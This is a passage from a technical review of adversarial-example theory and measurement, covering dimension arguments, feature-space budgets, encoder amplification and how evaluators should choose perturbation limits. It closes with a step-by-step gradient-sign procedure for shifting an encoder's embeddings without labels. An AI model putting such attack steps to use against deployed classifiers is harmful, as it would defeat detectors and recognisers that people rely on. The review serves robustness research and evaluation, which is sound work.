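At 96 pixels per side, the average VegSeed λ corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰. The highest density of such a class is at least the inverse of its volume, so U is enormous. The bound is therefore uninformative for changes smaller than those in the last column, whereas real attacks succeeded with root mean square changes of about 0.001 to 0.01.

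Some of the rise in λ may come from how it was measured. The method needs more images than coordinates, so the researchers used rotations, crops, filters and other alterations to produce at least 30,000 images per class. An image with 96 pixels per side has 27,648 coordinates, and a sample barely larger than that makes the box look too thin in its narrowest directions. At 32 pixels per side there are about ten images per coordinate, which largely avoids this problem, but even there λ is large enough to make the bound useless.

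Given these measurements, the proof does not establish that adversarial examples are inevitable for real images. The measurements don't prove that a robust classifier exists either, because that also depends on the separation between classes, which according to the paper is generally intractable to assess for real images.

Another version of the geometric argument doesn't depend on how natural images are distributed. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate of a 224 by 224 colour image, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. At least half of the copies then lie within an L2 distance of 0.23 from an error, although the noise itself has a length of about 39. This explains why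 an attack can be much smaller than the noise, but it assumes the 1% error rate.

The randomness can also come from the weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples by applying an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input space.

### Copying every pixel

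Copying each pixel k times raises the input dimension without adding anything to the picture. Suppose a classifier has a weight of 1 on a single pixel, and that pixel's value puts the score 0.3 above the decision boundary. After the pixel is copied four times, many sets of weights, including the two below, give every natural image the same score as before.

| Classifier | Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm | Smallest successful ε |
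|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Averages the copies | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Partly cancels them | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |

The two classifiers that use the copies agree on every natural image because the copies are always equal. An attacker can make the copies unequal by lowering the first three and raising the fourth. Each of these changes affects the classifier with cancelling weights twice as much as it would if that classifier averaged the copies.

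The largest possible gain from k copies is √k if the weights' L2 norm stays at its original value, as it roughly does under standard initialisation. For example, with 64 copies, 36 weights of 1/8 and 28 of −1/8 still add up to 1 and have an L2 norm of 1, but their L1 norm is 8.

Training on natural images does not remove such differences by itself. The copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so gradient descent on a linear classifier changes their weights by the same amount, and any differences between random starting weights remain. An L2 penalty shrinks these differences, because equal weights have the smallest L2 norm among weights that give the same scores.

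In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) tested a linear support vector machine (SVM), which has such a penalty. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation and added slight noise. The L2 norm of the perturbation that made the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31. The change per pixel stayed almost the same (0.16 and 0.155), although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, however, their convolutional networks became more vulnerable.

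Tanay and Griffin also challenge Goodfellow and colleagues' original argument, in which the attack's effect on the score grows in proportion to d. They point out that the score grows just as fast if the distributions of weights and pixels stay the same. This is true when added pixels repeat their neighbours and have similar weights. The square-root law assumes independent coordinates, for which the score grows only in proportion to √d.

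### Directions that the data hardly use

Weights that cancel across copied pixels are an example of what Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. If the data barely vary in some direction, a classifier can tilt its decision boundary along that direction with little effect on accuracy, but the boundary then passes much closer to the data.

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the weight vector from 9 degrees to 81 degrees away from the first direction changes only 0.2% of the decisions, but for a point at distance 1 along that direction, it reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16. This example has only two dimensions, so a classifier can be vulnerable to L2 attacks without having many input coordinates. More coordinates do let an attacker spread a fixed L2 change more thinly, which makes the change per pixel so small.

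High dimension is also not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on images of 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either all black or all white in the right half. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and give nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker has to turn the entire right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which changes each of those pixels by 0.5 and is easy to see.

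Data usually vary in far fewer directions (their intrinsic dimension) than they have coordinates (their ambient dimension). In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 coordinates, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. They give ranges because their three estimation methods produced different results.

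One paper analyses clusters of points. Each cluster varies in a few directions and has its own random offset in all the coordinates. A two-layer ReLU network can use this offset to recognise the cluster. Because the offset is the same for every member, the weights that respond to it act like a constant during training, but an attacker can change the offset. The paper proves that, once training has converged, the network still classifies ordinary points correctly, but the L∞ change needed to fool it tends to zero as the gap grows between the number of coordinates and the number of directions in which each cluster varies.

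Exact copies of pixels don't quite fit this model, because an offset would be the same on every copy and would give the network no reason to weight the copies differently. Leftover initial weights are a more likely cause in that case. In a 2023 analysis, Melamed and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to large initial weights and finite training. Haldar and colleagues argue that this effect disappears at convergence and is not the main cause, but accept that it may matter in practice, where training always stops after a finite time. Leftover initial weights would also fit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that networks revert to their initial gradients away from their training points.

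### How many inputs a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. They argue that this set has so many dimensions that every image is close to it.

To sample the set, they start from images of uniform noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances in the different directions, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 3 for equal variances in three directions and 2 for variances of 4, 1 and 1.

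| Network and data | Number of coordinates | Participation ratio, samples from the network's class | Participation ratio, natural images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, which matches images to text, the researchers found about the same dimension for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, they found lower dimensions in those with higher robust accuracy. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and some of their lowest-dimensional classes yielded samples people could recognise as horses, dogs or deer.

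This result is harder to interpret because the samples start as uniform noise, which already varies in all the available directions. If most noise images are close to the region a network assigns to the class, the samples barely move and keep the dimension of the noise. The measured dimension may therefore be as much a result of the distance to the class as a cause of it.

Dimension also can't determine robustness by itself. A two-class linear classifier always divides the space in half with a flat boundary, one half per class, and both halves have the full number of dimensions. This holds for the averaging and cancelling classifiers above, although changing the output of one takes twice the perturbation needed for the other. It also holds for the SVM that separates black from white, which tolerates any change below about 0.5 per pixel.

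Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a simplified model in which the class is an ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid is low-dimensional to about 50 when it has full dimension. A squared distance of 50 still corresponds to about 33 levels per coordinate, four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8, so the model reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

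### How linear a network has to be

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation also assumes that networks behave almost linearly near an image. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes at their boundaries. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces a method for finding every such boundary on a straight line between two inputs, and applies it to lines from images to their FGSM adversarial examples.

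These lines crossed many regions. In one comparison, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a random line, with the middle half of the ratios between 0.99 and 1.76. Along the way, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false.

Their results rule out exact linearity, but an attack can succeed without it. The change in the score depends only on the slope along the attacker's path. Suppose the gradient of the loss is (1, 1) at the start and (3.5, −1.5) further along. The gradient has changed by 250% of its original length, yet a step of ε in both coordinates has a predicted effect of 2ε on the loss at either point. An attacker who kept using the first gradient would miss a better direction but would still increase the loss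 as expected.

In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment with enlarged images, first-order predictions were off by a factor of about two but still accurate enough to explain the trend when the allowed perturbation was very small.

The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is harder to defend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in input crossed as few as one-fifth as many linear regions in networks trained with PGD or DiffAI, another robust training method, as in networks with standard training. The more robust networks were therefore also more linear. For a linear score, vulnerability depends on how steep the slope is relative to the margin, and robust training can make the slope both gentler and more constant.

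### Which dimension counts

The number of input coordinates a model responds to, and the strength of its response, predict its vulnerability better than the total number it receives. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that enlarged images without adding detail.

| Classifier | Increase in coordinates | Effect on vulnerability to a fixed change per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST | 51-fold | almost none |
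| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10, no defence | 64-fold | rises with √d |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-10, strongest adversarial training | 64-fold | little or none |

If the number of coordinates alone determined vulnerability, it would have risen in all three cases. The number of directions in which the images vary can't explain the difference between the two CIFAR-10 rows either, because the images were the same. The MNIST comparison is less direct because it also involves different data and a simpler model.

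The input dimension d still limits how small a successful perturbation can be. To first order, the smallest successful L∞ step is the margin divided by the L1 norm of the score's gradient. That norm equals the gradient's L2 norm times √m, where m = (L1 norm / L2 norm)² is the effective number of coordinates to which the model responds. This number can't exceed d, and it equals d when every coordinate of the gradient has equal magnitude. It is about 0.64d for a Gaussian gradient, and 50 for a gradient with equal magnitude in 50 coordinates and zero elsewhere.

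The directions in which the data vary determine how long the gradient must be to produce a given margin. Any extra length helps the attacker without improving the classifier's decisions on natural inputs. When a classifier averages k copies of each pixel, the input dimension m rises by a factor of k, but the gradient's length falls by a factor of √k, so the required step stays the same. When random initial weights keep the length constant, the required step shrinks by a factor of √k. The raw dimension therefore predicts the required step well for undefended networks whose gradients remain spread over all their inputs, as at initialisation, but poorly for models that have learned to average or ignore most of their inputs.

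## How large a step a learned feature vector needs

Systems that classify embeddings often have a linear head, so the smallest successful sign step is exactly the margin divided by the L1 norm of the weights. Relative to the normal spread of a coordinate, this step is usually larger for features than for pixels, because an embedding has fewer coordinates, training has moved its classes apart, and the data may leave fewer of its directions unused. The first reason has the strongest evidence, though few experiments compare pixels and features directly.

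### Fewer coordinates

For the idealised classifier with random weights, an embedding with 768 coordinates needs a step of 4.5% of the spread. That percentage is about 14 times the one for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 196 times as many coordinates.

In *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) trained small ReLU networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, using either all 784 pixels or only those that mattered most to an earlier network. For networks this small, mixed-integer programming can find the exact smallest L∞ change that causes an error. Reducing the input to 50 pixels raised the average size of this smallest change by almost 90%.

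The square-root law predicts a fourfold increase, so the observed increase is in the right direction but half the expected size. The selected pixels probably already carried much of the weight, so the effective number of coordinates would have fallen less than the raw number. The margins may also have shrunk. In networks with two hidden layers of 20 units, accuracy fell from 86.3% to about 77%.

### Larger margins

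Training an encoder tends to separate the classes, which can affect the step needed more than the number of features does. Suppose two classes have 768 features, each with a spread of 1 within a class, and the class means differ by 0.4 in every feature. A head with weights of equal size and an L1 norm of 768 gives a typical member a margin of 768 × 0.2. The attacker therefore needs a step of 0.2, half the gap between the means, regardless of the number of features. This is 20% of the spread, compared with 4.5% in the idealised calculation, because a typical member lies 5.5 standard deviations from the boundary instead of the one assumed there.

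*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) measured margins at several layers of a network. It estimated the L2 distance from a layer's activations to the decision boundary, then divided it by the square root of the summed variances of the layer's coordinates. This ratio equals the root mean square change per coordinate needed to reach the boundary, divided by the root mean square standard deviation of the coordinates, so it is a normalised budget for an L2 attack.

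They compared three CIFAR-10 networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but had test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The most accurate network had larger normalised margins than the least accurate one at the hidden layers, but slightly smaller margins at the input. Better features can therefore have larger margins even when the input margins are no larger. This evidence is indirect. The distances are linear estimates for correctly classified training images, and the least accurate network was trained on data with 20% of the labels corrupted.

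### Unused directions and crowded classes

A decision boundary can tilt towards the data along directions in which ordinary data barely vary. An embedding has room for fewer such directions than the raw input, but it may still have some.

*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) compares ordinary 2,048-number embeddings with embeddings constrained to vary in few directions. The constrained embeddings formed more clearly separated clusters, and a maximum-margin classifier performed better on them. This suggests that ordinary embeddings also contain variation that contributes little to classification. The comparison doesn't show that embeddings have fewer unused directions than images, or that any such difference explains the larger step.

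Compression can also make an attack easier by making the classes' weight vectors overlap. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so the classes' weight vectors can't all be perpendicular. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied this overlap in small linear networks with more classes than hidden coordinates, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They derived the most effective L2 perturbation from the overlap, and PGD produced nearly the same one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Close agreement is expected in a linear network because the gradient of the difference between two scores is the same everywhere.

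If a unit-length embedding coincides with its class's weight vector, and another class has a perpendicular weight vector of the same length, the embedding must move an L2 distance of 0.71 to reach the boundary between the two classes. If the cosine between the weight vectors is 0.8, the distance is only 0.32. Using fewer dimensions gives the attacker fewer coordinates to change, but it can also bring the weight vectors closer together and so reduce the distance to the boundary.

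### The same ε in different units

A budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, is common in tests on small images. Some encoders scale every embedding to length 1, so a typical coordinate of a 768-dimensional embedding has a size of 1/√768, or about 0.036. A sign step of 8/255 changes each coordinate by almost that much, and the whole perturbation has a length of 0.031 × √768 = 0.87. A perturbation of this length perpendicular to the embedding rotates it by 41 degrees.

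If the same encoder instead produced features with a spread of 1, the embedding would have a length of about 28. The perturbation would still have a length of 0.87 but would turn the embedding by less than 2 degrees. The table compares the two embeddings with an image whose pixels have a spread of 0.2, the value Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give for their data.

| Vector | Spread of a coordinate | 8/255 as a share of the spread | L2 length of the sign step |
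|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 colour image, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 16% | 12.2 |
| 768 features, unit length, means near zero | 0.036 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 768 features, spread of 1 | 1 | 3% | 0.87 |

Using the image's share of 16% gives an ε of about 0.006 for the unit-length embedding and 0.16 for the features with a spread of 1. This corrects the units, but the tests still aren't equally severe, because a 16% step is about 49 times the idealised minimum for the image and only 3.5 times the minimum for 768 features.

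One way to normalise a perturbation budget is to multiply the change to each neuron by that neuron's standard deviation. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did this in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, and set a minimum change for neurons that barely vary. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch. They saw no clear difference between scaled and unscaled limits, but they were comparing training methods, so the result doesn't show that an unscaled ε is a good measure of robustness.

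*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) divides the length of the shift in a layer's activations by the length of the activations. This is close to dividing by the features' spread only if the features average about zero, and the same is true of a budget based on mean absolute values.

### Embeddings that need only a small step

Large weights that nearly cancel reduce the required step, as they do for copied pixels. If two features almost always have the same value, weights of 10 and −9 give nearly the same score as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but with 10 and −9 the attacker needs only a nineteenth of the step.

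Correlated features can have this effect even with moderate weights. Take two features that each have a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their sum has a standard deviation of 2.0, while their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. For an input one standard deviation from the boundary, a head that uses the sum requires a step of 1.0, and a head that uses the difference requires 0.07. An evaluator can't detect the problem by standardising each feature separately, because both features already have a spread of 1. The evaluator also has to check how much ordinary data vary along the head's weight vector.

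Sequences of token embeddings are an exception because they have so many coordinates. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, by its own vector. In a sequence of 512 tokens with 768 numbers each, the attacker can change 393,216 coordinates, 2.6 times as many as in a 224 by 224 colour image. In the idealised calculation, the required step is 0.2% of the spread, compared with 0.3% for the image.

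Averaging the tokens before the head doesn't necessarily remove this advantage. Moving every token vector by ε moves the average by ε, so each token needs the same absolute step as the average. If the tokens vary independently, averaging 512 of them divides the spread by about 23, so a step of 4.5% of the average's spread is 0.2% of a single token's spread. If all the tokens vary together, the step is 4.5% of either spread.

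### Pixels and features on one task

No published study appears to compare attacks on pixels with attacks on a final embedding for the same task, with both budgets divided by the spread. The closest comparison is in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023). In split computing, a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. An attacker who intercepts the transmission can change the features directly.

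Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and attacked it with PGD under an L∞ limit. They applied the same numerical ε to the pixels and to the feature map from the second convolutional layer.

| ε | Accuracy, pixels attacked | Accuracy, feature map attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.68% | 98.89% |
| 0.03 | 94.27% | 96.24% |
| 0.05 | 78.64% | 88.63% |
| 0.07 | 31.59% | 67.98% |
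| 0.10 | 1.22% | 20.58% |

The feature attack reduced accuracy less than the pixel attack at every ε. By interpolation, accuracy fell to 50% at an ε of about 0.063 for pixels and 0.081 for features, a ratio of only 1.3.

Dividing each budget by the standard deviation of the values it perturbs could reverse the order. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of 0.31, so the pixel step is about 20% of it. The network applies batch normalisation, which standardises each channel, and then a ReLU. If the attack acts after both operations, and the channels are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 before the ReLU, their standard deviation after it is about 0.58. The feature step is then 14% of the standard deviation, less than the pixel step. This calculation depends on those assumptions, but it shows that comparing attacks at equal raw budgets doesn't settle the question.

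An intermediate feature map also differs from an embedding in dimension. For example, a map with 32 channels of 14 by 14 values contains 6,272 numbers, eight times as many as an MNIST image.

The paper also proves that attacks on features are less effective than attacks on inputs when both cause the same loss of information about the label. But equal information loss doesn't imply equal ε, so the theorem doesn't give the ratio of the two perturbation sizes.

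In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that attacking the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy more than attacking the pixels. They set each layer's L∞ limit in proportion to the average L∞ shift that a pixel attack caused there. Accuracy generally fell as they attacked deeper layers, but recovered somewhat in the last ones.

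This method of matching budgets favours the feature attack. The L∞ shift is the change in the most affected coordinate, but the limit derived from it applies to every coordinate. If the shifts of 512 coordinates look Gaussian, the largest is about three times the typical one. A limit equal to the largest shift then allows a perturbation about three times as long as the one the pixel attack produced. The result also may not hold for ordinary networks, because adversarial training had made these networks resistant only to pixel attacks.

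Even a reliable ratio between the budgets wouldn't show which part of a system is easier to attack, because an encoder can amplify changes to its input. *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* (2023) measured how far pixel attacks moved the output of an encoder used for image generation. With both spaces normalised, the largest change in the encoded image could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. Amplification that large could cancel a tenfold difference in the required step.

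### Published attacks on feature vectors

In *SafeGenes*, Zhan and Moore (2025) applied FGSM to protein language models they had adapted to predict whether a mutation causes disease. They changed the embedding coordinates of the normal and mutated sequences by ε = 0.01. They measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a model scores a random harmful mutation above a random harmless one. On mutations linked to cardiomyopathy, a group of heart muscle diseases, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. On mutations linked to arrhythmia, it fell from 0.80 to 0.78.

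ESM1b, one of the models tested, uses 1,280 numbers per amino acid, so the input for a protein with 500 amino acids has 640,000 coordinates. A sign step of 0.01 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of 8. Without knowing how widely the embedding values vary, we can't tell whether that is a small perturbation. Zhan and Moore tested FGSM at only one ε and didn't compare it with random perturbations of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the damage depends on following the gradient.

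In *Asynchronous Voice Anonymization Using Adversarial Perturbation On Speaker Embedding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used FGSM with ε = 0.02 to change a speaker embedding, then generated speech from it. To protect privacy, they wanted to make the speaker harder for software to recognise but not for people. Three listeners all agreed that the speaker sounded the same in 60.71% of 1,522 recordings.

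The researchers then tested recognition systems on those recordings alone, measuring the equal error rate, at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects speakers equally often. For a recogniser trained on original speech, the rate was 3.97% for men and 4.30% for women on speech regenerated from unmodified embeddings. It rose to 8.22% for men and 8.09% for women when the embeddings were modified. The relative size of the perturbation again depends on the scale of the features. In a unit-length embedding with 512 coordinates, an ε of 0.02 would give a perturbation of length 0.45. In features with a spread of 1, the same ε would change each feature by 2% of the spread.

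In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) used standardised features, so their ε is already a normalised budget. The features were engineered rather than learned, but the calculation is the same. One network classified websites as phishing or legitimate from 30 features, and another classified network traffic as normal or malicious from 42. FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced the phishing network's accuracy from about 91% to 30%, which leaves a third of its correct answers. The idealised classifier with 30 inputs would keep 19% of its decisions at that budget, so the drop is roughly as large as expected.

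| Attack | Coordinates | Scaling | ε | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and Moore, cardiomyopathy | 1,280 per amino acid in ESM1b | raw embedding units | 0.01 | AUC from 0.80 to 0.62, or from 0.78 to 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | one vector per recording | raw embedding units | 0.02 | error rate from about 4% to 8% |
| Rajhans and Khawarey, phishing | 30 | spread of 1 | 0.3 | accuracy from 91% to 30% |

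Rajhans and Khawarey also report that PGD, normally the stronger attack, reduced the phishing network's accuracy only to about 72% at the same budget. They attribute this to projection, but the more likely cause is that they used ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting value. Six of the ten budgets they tested were larger than that, so PGD could not use them in full. Projection only shortens perturbations that exceed ε, so it can't keep them well below the limit.

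They also report that robustness falls as the number of features grows, but their FGSM results show the opposite. Average accuracy over the range of budgets was 0.615 with 30 features and 0.692 with 42. The PGD averages do fall, from 0.756 to 0.733, but that attack was too weak to support the claim. The square-root law predicts that the required step differs by only 18% between 30 and 42 features, and differences between the two tasks could easily hide that.

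### Choosing a budget

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing the budget from the data and the head:

1. **Standardise.** Measure each coordinate's standard deviation on ordinary data and set its limit to a fixed share r of that value. If the relative sizes of coordinates within a block are meaningful, use one value for the whole block. Report any minimum limit for coordinates that barely vary, because the head may have large weights on them.
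2. **Calculate the exact minimum.** For a linear head, divide the gap between the correct class's score and a wrong class's score by the sum of sᵢ|w_yᵢ − w_jᵢ| over all coordinates, where sᵢ is the standard deviation. The smallest result over all wrong classes is the required r for that input. Report its distribution over the test set, not just the average. For a nonlinear head, the gradient of the gap gives an estimate.
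3. **Sweep ε.** Test budgets from well below the smallest required step to above the largest. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) uses nine values from 0 to 0.3 for images and chose the upper end because many undefended classifiers fail there. For embeddings, the calculation in step 2 provides the upper end.
4. **Compare with random signs.** Change every coordinate by the same amount as the attack does, but choose the signs at random and repeat the test several times. If this does as much damage, the gradient isn't contributing much.
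5. **Compare with PGD.** Multiply the step size by the number of steps to check that the attack can reach its limit. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) uses ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the limit from the original input. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps of ε/4 and five restarts, which leaves ample room to change direction. With a two-class linear head and no clipping, FGSM and a correctly configured PGD should flip the same decisions.
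6. **Compare with distances between classes.** Measure the perturbation's L2 length against half the distance between class means and against the distance to the nearest embedding of another class. If the lengths are similar, the attack may have produced an ordinary embedding of the other class instead of exploiting a weakness in the head.

Suppose an encoder produces unit-length embeddings with 768 coordinates, each with a spread of 0.036. A two-class linear head has Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, so their L1 norm is about 61. If the test inputs have margins distributed evenly between 0.2 and 0.4, the required steps range from 0.0033 to 0.0065, or 9% to 18% of each coordinate's spread.

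| ε | Share of the spread | L2 length | Shift from the sign step | Typical shift from random signs | Decisions flipped by the sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.003 | none |
| 0.005 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.014 | about half |
| 0.007 | 19% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.019 | all |
| 8/255 | 87% | 0.87 | 1.9 | 0.09 | all |

An evaluator who tests only ε = 0.001 may wrongly conclude that the system is robust, because no decision changes at that size. A step seven times larger flips every decision, while a random-sign step of the same size shifts the score by about a tenth of the smallest margin. At ε = 8/255 every decision also changes, but the perturbation is nearly as long as the embedding, so an evaluator who tests only that size learns little about sensitivity to small changes.

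A failed attack supports a claim of robustness only if an attack with the same normalised budget succeeds against a comparable undefended system. Otherwise, the attack may have failed only because of the scale of the features. For example, multiplying this encoder's output by 28 and dividing the head's weights by 28 leaves every decision on unperturbed inputs the same, but an ε of 0.005, which previously flipped about half the decisions, now flips none.

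## When the attacker can change only the raw input

A head that tolerates large changes to its features protects a system only against attackers who can change those features. If an attacker changes the pixels instead, a change too small to see may cause the encoder to move the embedding across the head's decision boundary. A feature-space attack may also find an embedding that the encoder cannot produce. A feature-space test can therefore understate or overstate the danger.

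### How an encoder amplifies a pixel step

Write φ(x) for the embedding of an image x, and let a linear head give it the score f(x) = w · φ(x) + b. The encoder's Jacobian J is a table of rates with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Its entry J_ji is the rate at which feature j rises as pixel value i rises. For a small pixel change δ,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses the same expansion to analyse how random noise moves CLIP's image embeddings.

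The score changes by w · (Jδ), which equals (Jᵀw) · δ. The vector Jᵀw is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, so the argument behind FGSM applies to it directly. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest shift in the score is

ε · ‖Jᵀw‖₁ = ε · Σᵢ |Σⱼ wⱼ J_ji|.

The outer sum runs over all the pixel values, 150,528 of them in a 224 by 224 colour image. A feature-space attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, a sum over perhaps 768 features. At the same margin |f(x)|, the smallest successful steps are

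ε_pixel = |f(x)| / ‖Jᵀw‖₁ and ε_feature = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

The ratio ε_feature / ε_pixel = ‖Jᵀw‖₁ / ‖w‖₁ is the encoder's amplification for that input and head. With an amplification of 50, a head that tolerates a change of 0.5 in every feature fails when every pixel value changes by 0.01, or about 2.5 levels of an 8-bit image.

### A two-layer example

Suppose an encoder takes four pixels as input and computes two ReLU features, each with a constant of 1. The head adds the two features and subtracts 2.

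| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of feature 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| Weights of feature 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −2 |
| Gradient of the score, Jᵀw | 5 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Change that lowers the score most | −ε | −ε | +ε | +ε |

The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) has features of 1.6 and 1.4 and a score of 1.0. To bring the score to zero, an attacker who edits the features has to lower both by 0.5. The absolute values of the entries of Jᵀw sum to 12, so an attacker who edits the pixels needs a step of only 1/12, or about 0.083, which is an amplification of 6. The pixel attack lowers the features by 0.17 and 0.83. Both stay positive, so the linear calculation is exact.

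Either feature alone would move by 10ε if the attacker targeted only that feature. The amplification is lower because pixels 2 and 3 affect the two features in opposite directions, so the attacker can't lower both by 10ε at once. Raising pixel 2, for example, lowers feature 1 but raises feature 2. In general, the amplification can't exceed the largest sum of absolute values in any row of J.

Like any feature budget, the amplification depends on the features' scale. Making both features ten times larger and the head's weights ten times smaller raises the amplification to 60 but doesn't change the pixel attack. Multiplying the amplification by the spread of a pixel and dividing it by the spread of a feature removes this dependence on scale. If the example's pixels vary independently with a spread of 0.2, each feature has a spread of about 1.02 before the ReLU, and the normalised amplification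 is only 1.2.

For a random linear encoder with independent pixels and a Gaussian head, the normalised amplification is about √(d/p), where d is the number of pixel values and p is the number of features. With 150,528 pixel values and 768 features, it is 14, which is also the ratio between the two input sizes under the square-root law. A trained encoder's amplification may be well above or below 14. An evaluator can measure it for any image by backpropagating the score's gradient through the encoder, which gives Jᵀw.

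### Noise, coarse patterns and fine patterns

Random noise shifts a score far less than an attack of the same size, so an encoder that barely reacts to noise can still have high amplification.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found this contrast in CLIP. They filtered progressively more fine detail out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared CLIP's embeddings before and after. The embeddings of photographs with Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 changed in almost exactly the same way as those of clean photographs. The embeddings of images attacked at only 1/255 changed abruptly once the filter removed the finer detail, which suggests that the attack depended on that detail.

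In another experiment, an attack limited to coarse patterns needed a maximum perturbation of 16/255 to do as much damage as an attack using fine patterns did at 2/255. The encoder can therefore amplify the best attack several times as much as it amplifies smooth changes such as shading.

An attacker may shift the embedding even without targeting the encoder. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, took images altered to fool other classifiers and measured their positions in CLIP's embedding space. The embeddings of FGSM images moved measurably, and moved farther as the perturbation budget grew. A simple detector based on this movement separated clean images from FGSM images at 8/255 with an AUC of 0.94, but its AUC was only 0.66 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. These results show that the embeddings moved, but do not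 show that CLIP would have misclassified the images.

### Attacking an encoder without labels

An attacker who knows the encoder but not the head can't compute Jᵀw. The attacker can still push the embedding away from its clean value by maximising

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

within the pixel budget, or pull it towards a chosen embedding z* by minimising ‖φ(x + δ) − z*‖². Neither objective needs a label, a list of classes or a head. *ATAC* (2025) maximises the L2 distance, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) instead minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both objectives have the same best perturbation.

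A gradient-sign version works as follows:

1. Compute the clean embedding and keep it fixed.
2. Add a small random change to the image.
3. Compute the new embedding and its squared distance from the clean or chosen one.
4. Propagate the gradient of that distance back to the pixels.
5. Move each pixel value by the step size, along the gradient's sign to push away or against it to pull closer.
6. Clip the result to the budget and the valid pixel range, then repeat from step 3.

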